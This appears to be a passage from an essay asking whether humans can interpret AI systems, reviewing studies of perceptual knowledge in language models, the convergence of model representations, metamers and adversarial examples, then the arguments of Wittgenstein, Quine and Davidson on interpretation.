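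There are good reasons to doubt that pictures were responsible for most of this. The models in each pair differ in many ways besides their training images, and neither company has published enough detail to separate the causes. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on earlier models by about as much for pitch and taste as for colour. Better training on text would explain that more easily than pictures would. Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, and it performed about as well as GPT-4. They cite this as further evidence that models struggle with the senses and movement, but it is also evidence that a model can reach GPT-4's level without training on images.

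Wu and colleagues got substantially better results by training models further on some of the Lancaster ratings, according to Trott and Bergen. The models may already have had the information and needed only to learn how people use the rating scale. But the ratings are human reports about perception, so the improvement doesn't show that the models could have worked everything out from ordinary text.

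Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If it contains a lot, learning from text overlaps with learning from the senses, and a text model's success is less surprising. They suggest building separate models of hearing or smell and testing whether each predicts human judgments better than language and vision do. These tests might show that some senses add very little.

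Most of these figures describe models from 2023, and today's models are far more capable. Marjieh and colleagues rightly call their results a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. Any information GPT-4 recovered must have been in the text, which may also contain information it failed to extract.

### Models that see

Most leading models can now also try to see that a particular mug is blue, which is different from knowing how colours look to people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

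Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants that may change the wording, the objects or the layout. Of the 544 questions, 316 come with a picture and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

The researchers scored the models in two main ways. Single-try accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right when it answers each one once. The stricter score is the share of question families it passes, and to pass a family it must answer all four questions correctly on each of four attempts. The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try but passed only 85.8% of families on average. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% on a single try and passed 92.4% of families (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest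 Questions*).

Some drop is inevitable, because anyone who makes occasional mistakes will sometimes make at least one across a family's 16 answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread at random, it would pass about $0.978^{16}$, or 70%, of the families. It passed far more, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families, which suggests trouble with particular kinds of question more than carelessness.

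Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the models' wrong answers to visual perception, although only 58% of the questions have a picture. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounts for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects for another 23%. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text, as one would expect if the detail they needed was missing when they began to reason.

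The exam makes the models' vision look worse than it is, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. Faisal reports that the people who checked the original questions averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the leading models' single-try scores. These people would probably also have failed some families if they had needed to answer 16 times without a mistake.

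This kind of selection can't explain all the difficulty. *HumanSightBench* (2026) argues that a test of human-level vision should establish that people can solve its questions, regardless of how models do on them. Its 2,876 questions range from reading text to following moving objects, and it too found consistent weaknesses in models on tasks that are easy for people.

One explanation is that models turn what they see into something like language before they reason about it. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a test of earlier models. The test's creators blame the models' failures on this "verbalization bottleneck". A person describing a tangle of coloured strings over the telephone would lose much the same information, such as which string passes under which. The explanation fits the errors with paths and positions in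 *Humanity's First Exam*, but fits the miscounting less well, since "seven mugs" is easy to put into words.

Vision did not immediately give models a human sense of what objects are for, either. In *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures of objects and asked what a person could do with them, for example whether someone of a given size could sit on a ledge. The best model got 18% right, while people got between 81% and 85%. The models dated from 2025 or before, and the test was harsh, because the researchers kept revising questions until models failed them and counted only answers that included every correct option and no wrong ones. Still, the result suggests that a shortage of pictures was not the only cause of the early weakness on movement.

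The third premise is hard to defend for sight. The best models correctly answer almost every question on a test that researchers built from questions earlier models had failed. Their remaining mistakes fall into recognisable kinds, which an interpreter can learn to allow for. The premise is more plausible for touch, smell, taste and bodily movement, which most models learn about only from text and pictures.

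### Swapped colours and borrowed reports

Suppose that one person experiences red the way another experiences green, and vice versa. Both learned as children to call tomatoes red and grass green, so they use the words the same way. They also agree about which colours are alike, because their experiences of all the other colours are swapped in a way that preserves the similarities. John Locke described such a case with the colours of violets and marigolds, and philosophers now call it the inverted spectrum. If it is possible, two people's tables of similarity judgements can match perfectly while their experiences differ.

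A naming test easily detects one version of the problem, in which a system connects words or codes with the wrong colours. This mistake is surprisingly hard to detect from a similarity table alone. If someone swaps the labels "red" and "orange" in the invented human table above, the new table still correlates with the original at 0.76. In a naming test, a system with the same swap will call #FF0000 "orange". The colour-naming test by Marjieh and colleagues therefore provides information that their similarity ratings could not.

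An inversion of experience alone is much harder to detect, because it leaves colour names unchanged as well. One reply is that human colours are not symmetrical enough to swap without anyone noticing. Dark yellow, for example, looks brown, which most people consider a different colour, but dark blue still looks blue. Someone whose yellow and blue were swapped should therefore give odd answers about dark shades. This reply rules out many inversions of human experience, but it doesn't rule out a system that gives all the right answers and experiences nothing.

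A matching table leaves out what an experience is like for the one having it, which Nagel said people cannot know about bats. This omission matters less for interpretation than it may seem to. Two people who saw colors inverted relative to each other could discuss tomatoes and traffic lights for a lifetime without misunderstanding each other, and biologists interpret bats' behavior without knowing what their experience is like.

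A more serious possibility is that a model is only repeating what people say about perception. A biologist who knows about bat hearing could accurately fill in a table of which echoes sound alike to a bat without having that hearing herself. Similarly, a model might report that people find red and orange alike without treating them as alike itself. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked the models how much they experienced things through the senses. The models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience them, which made the answers explicitly predictions about people.

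The models in the study by Marjieh and colleagues could not have copied the human ratings of pitch and consonants, because those ratings were new and so were not in the training text. But that text probably included the theories that explain such ratings. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for its reasons, it mentioned octaves and frequency ratios for pitch, and the place in the mouth where a speaker forms each consonant. It may have worked out its ratings from textbook knowledge, much as a deaf student of music theory could.

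If a text model learned how people perceive things from their descriptions, that would still count as sensory overlap. Blind people can reason about the colour of an unfamiliar gem by the same indirect route. This route reaches only what people have described, or what follows from their descriptions. A text model might predict very well how people compare sugar and quinine, but it would have no basis for predictions about a new flavour that nobody had written about.

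Repeating people's descriptions can't explain a model's success with new pictures. Google DeepMind has kept 432 of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* private, and a model can't work out from text about mugs how many mugs in an unpublished picture have no steam. A model that regularly gets such questions right must be getting the answer from the pixels.

Correct answers still don't reveal how a system arrived at them. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) argues that researchers can't tell from a model's successes or failures whether it processes language as people do until they know what is going on inside it. The same applies to colour ratings. A model that has only learned what people say about red could produce the same ratings as a model that itself places red near orange. Researchers have to compare the models' internal activations to tell them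 apart.

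## Whether humans and AI systems form the same internal representations

Researchers can find out whether a model places red near orange by recording its activations. They give the model many items, take the vector each one produces in some layer, and count two items as similar if their vectors are close together. This gives them a similarity table like the ones built from people's ratings, but based on the model's activations instead of its answers. If such tables were much the same for humans and AI systems, the third premise would be hard to defend for internal representations, because an interpreter could expect a system to group things roughly as she does.

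### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on one shared way of representing the world, even when they learn from different data, for different purposes and through different senses. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a dog on a lawn and the sentence "a dog on a lawn" are like two shadows of the same scene. A model that learns from enough photographs and one that learns from enough sentences should therefore come to measure similarity between things in much the same way.

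The researchers tested this on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Image models received only the pictures, and language models only the captions. For each picture, the researchers listed the ten other pictures whose vectors were nearest in the image model. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then counted how many items appeared on both lists. The score is the average share of neighbours in common,

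$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^{\text{image}}_k(i)\cap N^{\text{text}}_k(i)|}{k},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $k$ is the length of each list, and $N_k(i)$ is the list for item $i$. Identical lists give a score of 1. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, since each list has ten of the 1,023 other items.

Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the image models, and better image models shared more with the language models. But the score reached only 0.16, which is fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with a lot still to explain. They found a similar trend when they compared 78 image models with one another. The models that could do the most tasks were alike, while the weak ones differed in many ways.

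"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why AI models might come to form similar representations. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent things than one that does only a few. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, a tendency that grows with size, which should keep large models from each finding a different complicated solution.

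Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. This world is a series of separate events, and each event has exactly one picture and one description. A model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. Under mild conditions, the best such model gives observations $a$ and $b$ the similarity

$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+\text{constant},$$

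where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur close together, and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are their separate probabilities. If rain and umbrellas occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 8 plus the constant. Pictures of rain and umbrellas occur together exactly as often as descriptions of them do, so the image model and the text model arrive at the same similarities.

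A case study on colour suggests that something like this happens with real data. The researchers worked out which colours tend to occur together in photographs, and separately took the colour similarities that language models had learned from text. Both gave roughly the layout of human colour perception. This may explain how GPT-4 could reproduce the colour wheel from web colour codes.

However, real pictures and sentences don't pair up one to one. A photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and any description of a total solar eclipse leaves out some of what a person sees. Huh and colleagues accept that two models' representations can match only as far as their inputs carry the same information, and that models built for one narrow purpose may not converge at all. They also point out that AI developers often try to imitate human reasoning and tend to use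 the same kinds of hardware. Models could therefore become similar because people build them in similar ways, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Why the choice of measure matters

Some measures of agreement give high scores to models that have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. On measures that compare the overall shape of two sets of vectors, scores rise by chance as the vectors gain dimensions. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which rises by chance as the number of layers grows. Larger models have more dimensions and more layers, so they would seem to converge even if their representations were not becoming more alike.

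The correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then calculate the score again. Many repetitions show how high the score can get by chance. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right),$$

where $s$ is the original score and $\tau$ is a level that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

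Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. When they measured agreement with linear CKA, a common measure of overall shape, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are. They named this weaker hypothesis after Plato's student Aristotle.

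Even the agreement on neighbours depends on how many neighbours the researchers ask for. Suppose they test two models on eight captioned photographs. Four show a standing poodle, a lying poodle, a standing beagle and a lying beagle, and the other four show two makes of car, each from the same two angles. An image model places each dog nearest to the other dog in the same pose, and each car nearest to the other car seen from the same angle. A language model reading the captions pairs the dogs by breed and the cars by make. If the researchers ask for three neighbours, both models list the other three dogs for every dog and the other three cars for every car, so the score is 1. If they ask for only one neighbour, the models never agree, and the score is 0.

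Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found a less extreme version of this in real models. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about the nearest 1%, which tests only rough agreement. The researchers kept the lists at ten but enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, so each model could find much closer matches. The score for an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models with the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the size of the collection alone didn't cause the fall. When the lists grew with the collection, so that they still covered the nearest 1%, the score for image and language models hardly changed.

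Image and language models therefore agree roughly on what kind of thing a picture shows, but much less on which pictures of that kind are most alike. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) gives the example that it is easier to tell that a picture contains a dog than to distinguish a brown dog chasing a red ball from one chasing a blue ball.

Part of the disagreement between language models and image models could come from the captions, since a language model cannot group dogs by pose if the captions never mention pose. To check this, Koepke and colleagues used descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. Longer descriptions improved agreement, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, and agreement remained well below the level between two image models.

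The size of the gap depends on the measure. Agreement between image and language models was 83–92% of that level on linear CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between pictures. It was only 51–58% when the researchers ranked all pairs of pictures by similarity and correlated the rankings. When they ranked only pairs within the same category, it was 77–85%. This is higher than one would expect if the models shared little beyond broad categories, so their fine structure is partly shared.

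Evidence is also mixed on whether better language models agree more with image models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that agreement levelled off among the recent ones when they measured ability by tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) recovered the trend with 21 language models by using better captions. The correlation between agreement and scores on a general-knowledge test was 0.66 for detailed captions written by people, but 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 when the detailed captions were cut to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with agreement.

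The same study partly answers the question that Huh and colleagues left open about their score of 0.16. Good captions raised the score above 0.3, so poor captions had lowered it. But models with the same kind of input scored about 0.5 with each other, so a real difference remained. Because the study used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, it supports the trend only for rough agreement.

Even a perfect similarity score would not show that the models represent reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models are becoming more alike but objects that reality is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. If an internal state becomes active for horses and also for cows seen at dusk, it might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or cow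 at dusk" and always be right. Statistics on when the state is active cannot settle which it represents, and two models with the same state would agree perfectly either way. This is a good objection to the hypothesis's philosophical claim, but it does not cast doubt on the measured similarities.

### Images and sounds that only one network recognises

These studies mostly compare AI models with each other, and models could converge on a way of representing the world that people don't share. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports evidence against this, finding that agreement between image and language models reflects subtle distinctions that people also make. But that approach starts from ordinary pictures, and an image model could group all of those as a person would and still respond very differently to other images.

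Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for such images. In colour vision, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. A screen, for example, can mix red and green light to match the yellow of a single wavelength. The researchers made the equivalent for neural networks. They gave a network a natural image and recorded its activations at one stage, then adjusted random noise little by little until it produced almost the same activations at that stage. Everything the network did after that stage was also nearly the same, including the label it gave.

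Any system that recognises things has to ignore some differences. A person recognises the word "rain" in many voices, and a dog from many angles. If a network ignores the same differences as people, its metamer for a picture of a dog may look odd, but people should still recognise the dog.

People could recognise most metamers from the early stages, but not from the late ones. When they sorted the images into 16 categories, their answers were close to chance for the last stages of all ten standard image networks. Many of these images looked like noise. Two networks trained to recognise speech gave similar results when people had to identify a word from a list of 793. Metamers from networks trained without human labels were no easier to recognise, and neither were those from networks trained to rely less on texture.

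Three of the image networks ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark of how well networks predict brain responses. A network can thus do very well on one test of likeness to the brain and fail another completely. The results can differ because the benchmark uses a given set of images, while the metamer method searches for images that reveal a difference. People rarely see pictures like these in ordinary life, so the failure matters less for everyday interpretation than for the claim that networks see as people do.

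Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers too, and the metamers that were hard for people were mostly hard for other networks. So each network seems to have its own quirks, which is some evidence against the idea that all networks are converging. People may have individual quirks as well, but nobody can check, because making metamers requires a complete record of a system's activations and control over its input. Feather and colleagues doubt that quirks are inevitable, because certain changes to a network's design or training reduced them. This shows that a recognition system can have fewer quirks, but not that the human brain does. The networks also date from 2023 or before, and people still recognised late-stage metamers from the improved networks less well than natural images.

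### Patterns that people do not use

Training on adversarial examples was one of the changes that helped. These are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives the wrong answer. For example, a network might label a picture "cat" when it still looks like a dog to everyone.

Many researchers used to treat such mistakes as flaws in the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the network is often responding to something real in the picture. By a feature they mean any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, such as how furry the thing in a picture is. For a task with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if

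$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\geq\rho$$

for some $\rho$ above zero, which means that it tends to be positive for one label and negative for the other. It is robust if it stays useful even after the most damaging small change to each input. Furriness is probably robust, since altering a few pixels imperceptibly won't make a dog look bald. A faint regularity in the pixels may be just as useful but easy to reverse.

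Their main experiment used these faint regularities alone. The researchers altered each training picture slightly so that a network would give it a different, randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. They trained a new network on this set, and it did well when tested on unaltered pictures with the right labels. Since the training labels no longer matched what people could see in the pictures, the network must have learned from the small alterations, and what it learned was also true of normal pictures.

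Ilyas and colleagues use this to explain why an alteration made to fool one network often fools others. Different networks learn the same faint patterns from the same kind of data. Unlike the quirks that the metamers showed, which were peculiar to single networks, these patterns are shared among networks but not with people. The researchers acknowledge that the explanation doesn't cover every case, because some adversarial examples can be built without exploiting any useful pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes whether the patterns should be called real features.

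People may have some sense of what the networks respond to. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 abstract images that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob it labelled "bagel". Participants guessed which of two labels the network had chosen, and they were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. When the wrong option was the network's own second choice ("pretzel", for the blob), 91% of people still did better than chance. In another version, people said what they thought each image was, choosing from all 48 labels, and 90% agreed with the network more often than chance.

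The last figure is less impressive than it looks because chance is about 2% with 48 labels, and a person could beat that by agreeing with the network on only a few images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined the agreement and found it weak and highly variable. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and of alternative labels, agreement fell almost to chance. Their conclusion seems better supported. A person can notice that a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel without seeing the blob as the network does.

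Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks what these patterns tell us about the world. Some may be real properties that people cannot perceive. A network that sorts things by them would then have a category that is correct but foreign to us, and some sciences might come to depend on it. Other patterns may be artefacts of deep learning, comparable to lens flare in a photograph, which helps predict roughly where the sun was but is not part of the landscape.

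Buckner thinks we need a theory of such artefacts before we can tell them apart from other patterns. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues does not let us make this distinction, because it shows only that the patterns help predict labels, and artefacts can do that too. So an interpreter who finds a strange category in a network should not assume either that the network is confused or that it has discovered something.

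### Training models on human similarity judgements

Researchers can also train a model to group things more as people do. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for image models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, using an odd-one-out task. A person looks at three pictures and picks the one that fits least well, showing that she finds the other two more alike. A model's odd one out is the picture left after pairing the two with the most similar vectors.

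Training requires far more judgements than people could provide, so the researchers took one image model as a "teacher" and learned a simple linear transformation of its vectors that predicted people's choices among pictures of everyday objects. The transformed model agreed with people on 61.7% of the test questions. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 67%. The researchers then used the teacher to answer a very large number of new questions about ImageNet pictures, and trained other models to match its answers and its level of certainty in each. A linear transformation was enough, which suggests that much of the information about human similarity judgements was already in the teacher's vectors, but weighted differently from how people weight it.

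To test the retrained models, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of question. The scores show how often a model picked the same picture as the majority of people. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| What the three pictures show | Models before | Models after | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things from broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
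| Things from the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two things from one category and one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models improved most on questions about things from broadly different categories, where the weakest model had started close to guessing. One standard model had placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their similar texture, colour or background, and after training it placed them near other animals. The retrained models agreed with the majority on these questions more often than a typical person did. They also became less certain on the questions that took people longer to answer. On questions about things from the same category, no model reached the human level, and the one that was already best did not improve.

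The training usually made the models better at other tasks as well. In 32 of 40 comparisons they became better at recognising a category from a single example, and they made fewer mistakes on photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong. This gives some support to the idea that useful representations resemble each other, since grouping things as humans do helped the models. But the models had not found this grouping by themselves. Two Gemini models, the newer of them from 2025, did only about as well as the better image models had done before the extra training. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that their method ignores context, that people in different cultures may group things differently, and that models trained to copy human judgements can copy human mistakes too.

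Their finding that image models do badly on broad comparisons is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' finding that models agree best on coarse structure, because "coarse" can mean two things. In the nearest-neighbour tests, models agree on coarse structure if they put dogs with dogs and cars with cars, and most image models already do this about as well as people. The broad comparisons test how models relate whole categories, such as whether they group a lizard with a fish or with a fern. Agreement is therefore best for everyday categories, and weaker both for the larger groups they belong to and for the differences within them.

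People also disagree about such questions. When the three things came from broadly different categories, a person sided with the majority only 62% of the time. Two people who disagree about whether the lizard or the fern is the odd one out can still talk about lizards and ferns without misunderstanding each other. Interpretation therefore can't require similarity structures to match closely, and an AI system that differs from people about as much as they differ from one another doesn't support the third premise. The late-stage metamers are better evidence for it, because people could not recognize those images at all. But a network that responds strangely to noise may still sort ordinary photographs in ways that people can follow.

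## What interpreting a speaker requires

We can interpret a speaker without having identical senses or closely matching similarity structures, so anyone who defends the second premise has to say what else an interpreter and a speaker must share. Philosophers have suggested a way of life, a body of beliefs and common surroundings. Daniel Dennett requires much less. He thinks it is enough that we can predict what the speaker does by treating it as rational.

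### Wittgenstein's lion

The best-known argument that understanding a speaker requires a shared way of life is Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. He didn't explain the remark, and people often quote it without the preceding ones, which are about the idea that other people's thoughts and feelings are hidden from us. Wittgenstein says that when we see someone writhing in pain from an obvious injury, we don't think her feelings are hidden. But he adds that one person can be a complete enigma to another, as travellers discover in a country with entirely strange traditions, even if they have mastered its language. They don't understand the people there, and this isn't because they can't hear what those people are saying to themselves.

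Suppose a visitor who speaks perfect English hears her host say "You must come round for dinner some time", and turns up the next evening. She doesn't know the practice of using this sentence as a friendly way of saying goodbye. A record of the words running through the host's head wouldn't help her much, since he may not have been thinking about dinner at all. The lion would be even harder to understand, because we share far fewer practices with it.

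Wittgenstein used the phrase "form of life" for the activities in which a language has its place, though he never defined it. In one of his examples, a grocer reads "apples" on a customer's list, goes to the container with that label and takes out five. Williams, in *The Human Form of Life*, argues that the grocer's reading and reaching are a single activity, and that we can't separate mastery of a language from the body of the animal that speaks it. Even measuring with a metre stick requires a hand that can grip, an eye that can guide it and a back that bends. Williams thinks humans have many cultures but one form of life, because language runs through every part of it.

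On the strong reading of Wittgenstein's remark, no human could ever understand the lion, because words get their meaning from a form of life and the lion's is not ours. Gary Levvis's *Why We Would Not Understand a Talking Lion* agrees with Wittgenstein in its title. On the weak reading, understanding the lion would require knowing its words and also learning what lions do with them, which might take years of living near lions.

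*Speaking Lions* (1976) responds to the remark by asking "why not, for heaven's sake?" It also asks which language the lion speaks and who "we" are, since its author can't understand Basque or Hittite but has friends who can. The question about language is serious, because a lion that speaks English must use at least some English words roughly as other speakers do, or there is no reason to call it English. A lion that says "The zebras are at the river" when they are there has already told us something. If it makes noises that nobody could ever connect with anything it sees or does, it is hard to say why we should call this talking. The strong reading therefore has trouble describing a lion that talks but that nobody could understand.

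Lions and people also have much in common, including hunger, thirst, injury, sleep and the care of their young. Margaret Masterman, a student of Wittgenstein's who later founded a research unit for computer processing of language, thought that speakers of different languages share a stock of situations outside language. According to *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence* (Penco, 2024), she used ants as her example of creatures that don't share these situations with us, because they neither sleep nor dream. Biologists have since observed fire ants taking short naps, so ants differ from us a little less than she thought.

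The weak reading is more plausible, and it fits the traveller, who can eventually come to understand the people around her. But on this reading, a shared life only helps an interpreter. The less she shares with a speaker, the longer she will need and the more mistakes she will make, and we can't tell from the remark at what point interpretation becomes impossible.

### Our words without our life

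We can watch how the lion lives but would have to learn its words, whereas a language model produces words we already know without living a human life.

In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs asked GPT-3 a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, which was whether it had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. GPT-3 answered that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. The answer reads just like a person's, but GPT-3 had not lived through a pandemic.

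Durt and colleagues explain this by the patterns in human language. People speak and write largely by combining stock phrases and familiar sequences in new ways. A model that has learned these patterns can rearrange them into text that makes sense to readers, who supply the missing context themselves and may even imagine an author who felt the anxiety. The researchers conclude that we can explain how models write so well without crediting them with understanding. That is a good reason not to infer understanding from fluent text alone, but it doesn't show that a fluent model has none.

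People listening to the lion would understand too little, but people reading GPT-3's answer are likely to think they understand it when they don't. If a friend says that she is exhausted, we can predict that she'll want to sit down, but we couldn't predict this about GPT-3 if it wrote the same sentence.

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt calls the text around a word its co-text, which is only part of its context. The rest includes the situation, what people are doing and the world they live in. "This is a very insightful paper" may be praise or sarcasm, and a reader can't tell which from the words alone. Durt thinks that language models work only with co-text. They still do remarkably well, because the people who wrote their training text were living in the wider context when they wrote it.

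An interpreter who has only a chatbot's replies is in a similar position, because she can check her reading only against more text. Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, give her more evidence. If an agent writes that it will run the tests before it changes a file, she can check whether it does.

Penco is more optimistic than Durt about fitting AI into Wittgenstein's philosophy. Wittgenstein described thinking as operating with signs and understanding a language as mastering a technique, and a chatbot has clearly mastered some technique. Penco compares it to an aeroplane, which flies by a different technique from a bird. He also warns against treating the two techniques as alike, since people and models learn language so differently:

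- Children need very little language to learn from, because they learn in the middle of other activities, while models need an enormous amount.
- Children start with perception, emotion and physical play and reach abstract ideas years later, while models get science and literature from the outset.
- Models may sort words and situations in ways that people can't grasp.

These differences make some misreadings likely. A child who can explain photosynthesis can also tell whether a cup is upside down, so we would expect the same of a model that explains photosynthesis, and we might be wrong. An interpreter who knows how models learn can allow for this. Penco also mentions an older suggestion that dealing with robots might bring them into our form of life. This has begun to happen in a small way, now that programmers and coding agents review each other's work. Interpreting these agents requires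 some regular connection between what they write and what they do, but it doesn't require that they have a human life.

### Quine's rabbit

The American philosopher W. V. Quine asked how an interpreter could begin without a shared language. In *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist visits people whose language is unrelated to any she knows, and nobody can translate for her. A rabbit runs past, one of the speakers says "Gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit" as a first guess.

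To test the guess, she has to recognise "yes" and "no". She can repeat a speaker's own statements to him and note how he responds, since he will presumably agree with them. She then asks "Gavagai?" in many situations, some with rabbits and some without, and records whether he agrees. Quine defined a sentence's "stimulus meaning" as all the stimulation that would prompt a yes, together with all the stimulation that would prompt a no.

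Even a complete record would leave several translations open. "Gavagai" might refer to whole rabbits, to their attached parts, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is there, so are its parts and its current stage. Pointing doesn't help, because a finger that touches a rabbit also touches a part of one. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But she first has to translate "is the same as", and the words she chooses might mean "belongs to the same animal as". In that case, a speaker talking about rabbit parts would also say yes.

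Quine concluded that two incompatible translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. He thought there was no further fact about which manual is correct, even inside the speakers' heads, so on his view more evidence could not settle the question.

Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that the way words combine narrows the choice of translations. Suppose the speakers refuse to say "brown gavagai" about a white rabbit with one brown foot. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, they should accept the phrase, because the foot is a brown rabbit part. A defender of Quine can reply that their word for "brown" means "part of a brown animal", but the translation gets more contrived with each adjustment. Quine and Evans disagree about whether a contrived translation is false or only inconvenient.

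Indeterminacy doesn't help the case against interpreting AI systems, because Quine thought that it also arises between people who share a language. An English speaker could reinterpret her neighbour's word "rabbit" in the same way, although they have the same senses and the same kind of body. If indeterminacy prevents people from knowing what an AI system means, it also prevents them from knowing what anyone else means. However, the linguist relied on the speaker also being able to see the rabbit and noticing it, and an AI system might not do either.

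### Davidson's principle of charity

Donald Davidson built on Quine's example in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). He asked how an interpreter could work out what a speaker means and what he believes when she knows neither. Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet". If the interpreter knew what Kurt believed about the weather and that he was expressing that belief, she could work out what his words mean. She could also work out his belief from the meaning of his words, but she doesn't know that either, so she needs a way to find out both together.

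Davidson's starting point is that she can often tell that Kurt accepts a sentence as true before she knows what it means. She then works in three steps:

1. She looks for words that behave like "and", "not" and "every", using the sentences that speakers accept or reject whatever happens and the inferences they make.
2. She turns to sentences that speakers accept at some times and reject at others, and looks for what has changed around them.
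3. She interprets the remaining sentences, such as those about history or physics, through their connections with the ones she has already interpreted.

In the second step, she notices that Kurt usually accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him, and proposes that

$$\text{“Es regnet” is true when } x \text{ says it at time } t \iff \text{it is raining near } x \text{ at } t.$$

She wants a theory that uses a limited number of words and rules to give such a condition for every sentence Kurt could say. She can test it on sentences he has not said before.

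The second step works only if Kurt is usually right about the weather. Davidson therefore adopted the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should take a speaker to be mostly right and mostly consistent. The rule still allows for some mistakes. Davidson gave the example of a companion who sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. The companion may have misjudged the smaller mast's position, or she may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. The interpreter has to decide from what else she says about boats.

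If a chatbot says the capital of Australia is Sydney but uses "capital" correctly for France, Japan and Brazil, the best interpretation is that it is wrong about Australia. If it instead gives Istanbul for Turkey and New York for the United States, it may be using "capital" to mean the largest city.

Davidson considered charity necessary for interpretation. Someone who believes the earth is flat needs many true beliefs about the earth, such as that people live on it, before we can say her mistake is about the earth. If nearly everything we took her to believe were false, we would have no grounds for saying what her beliefs were about.

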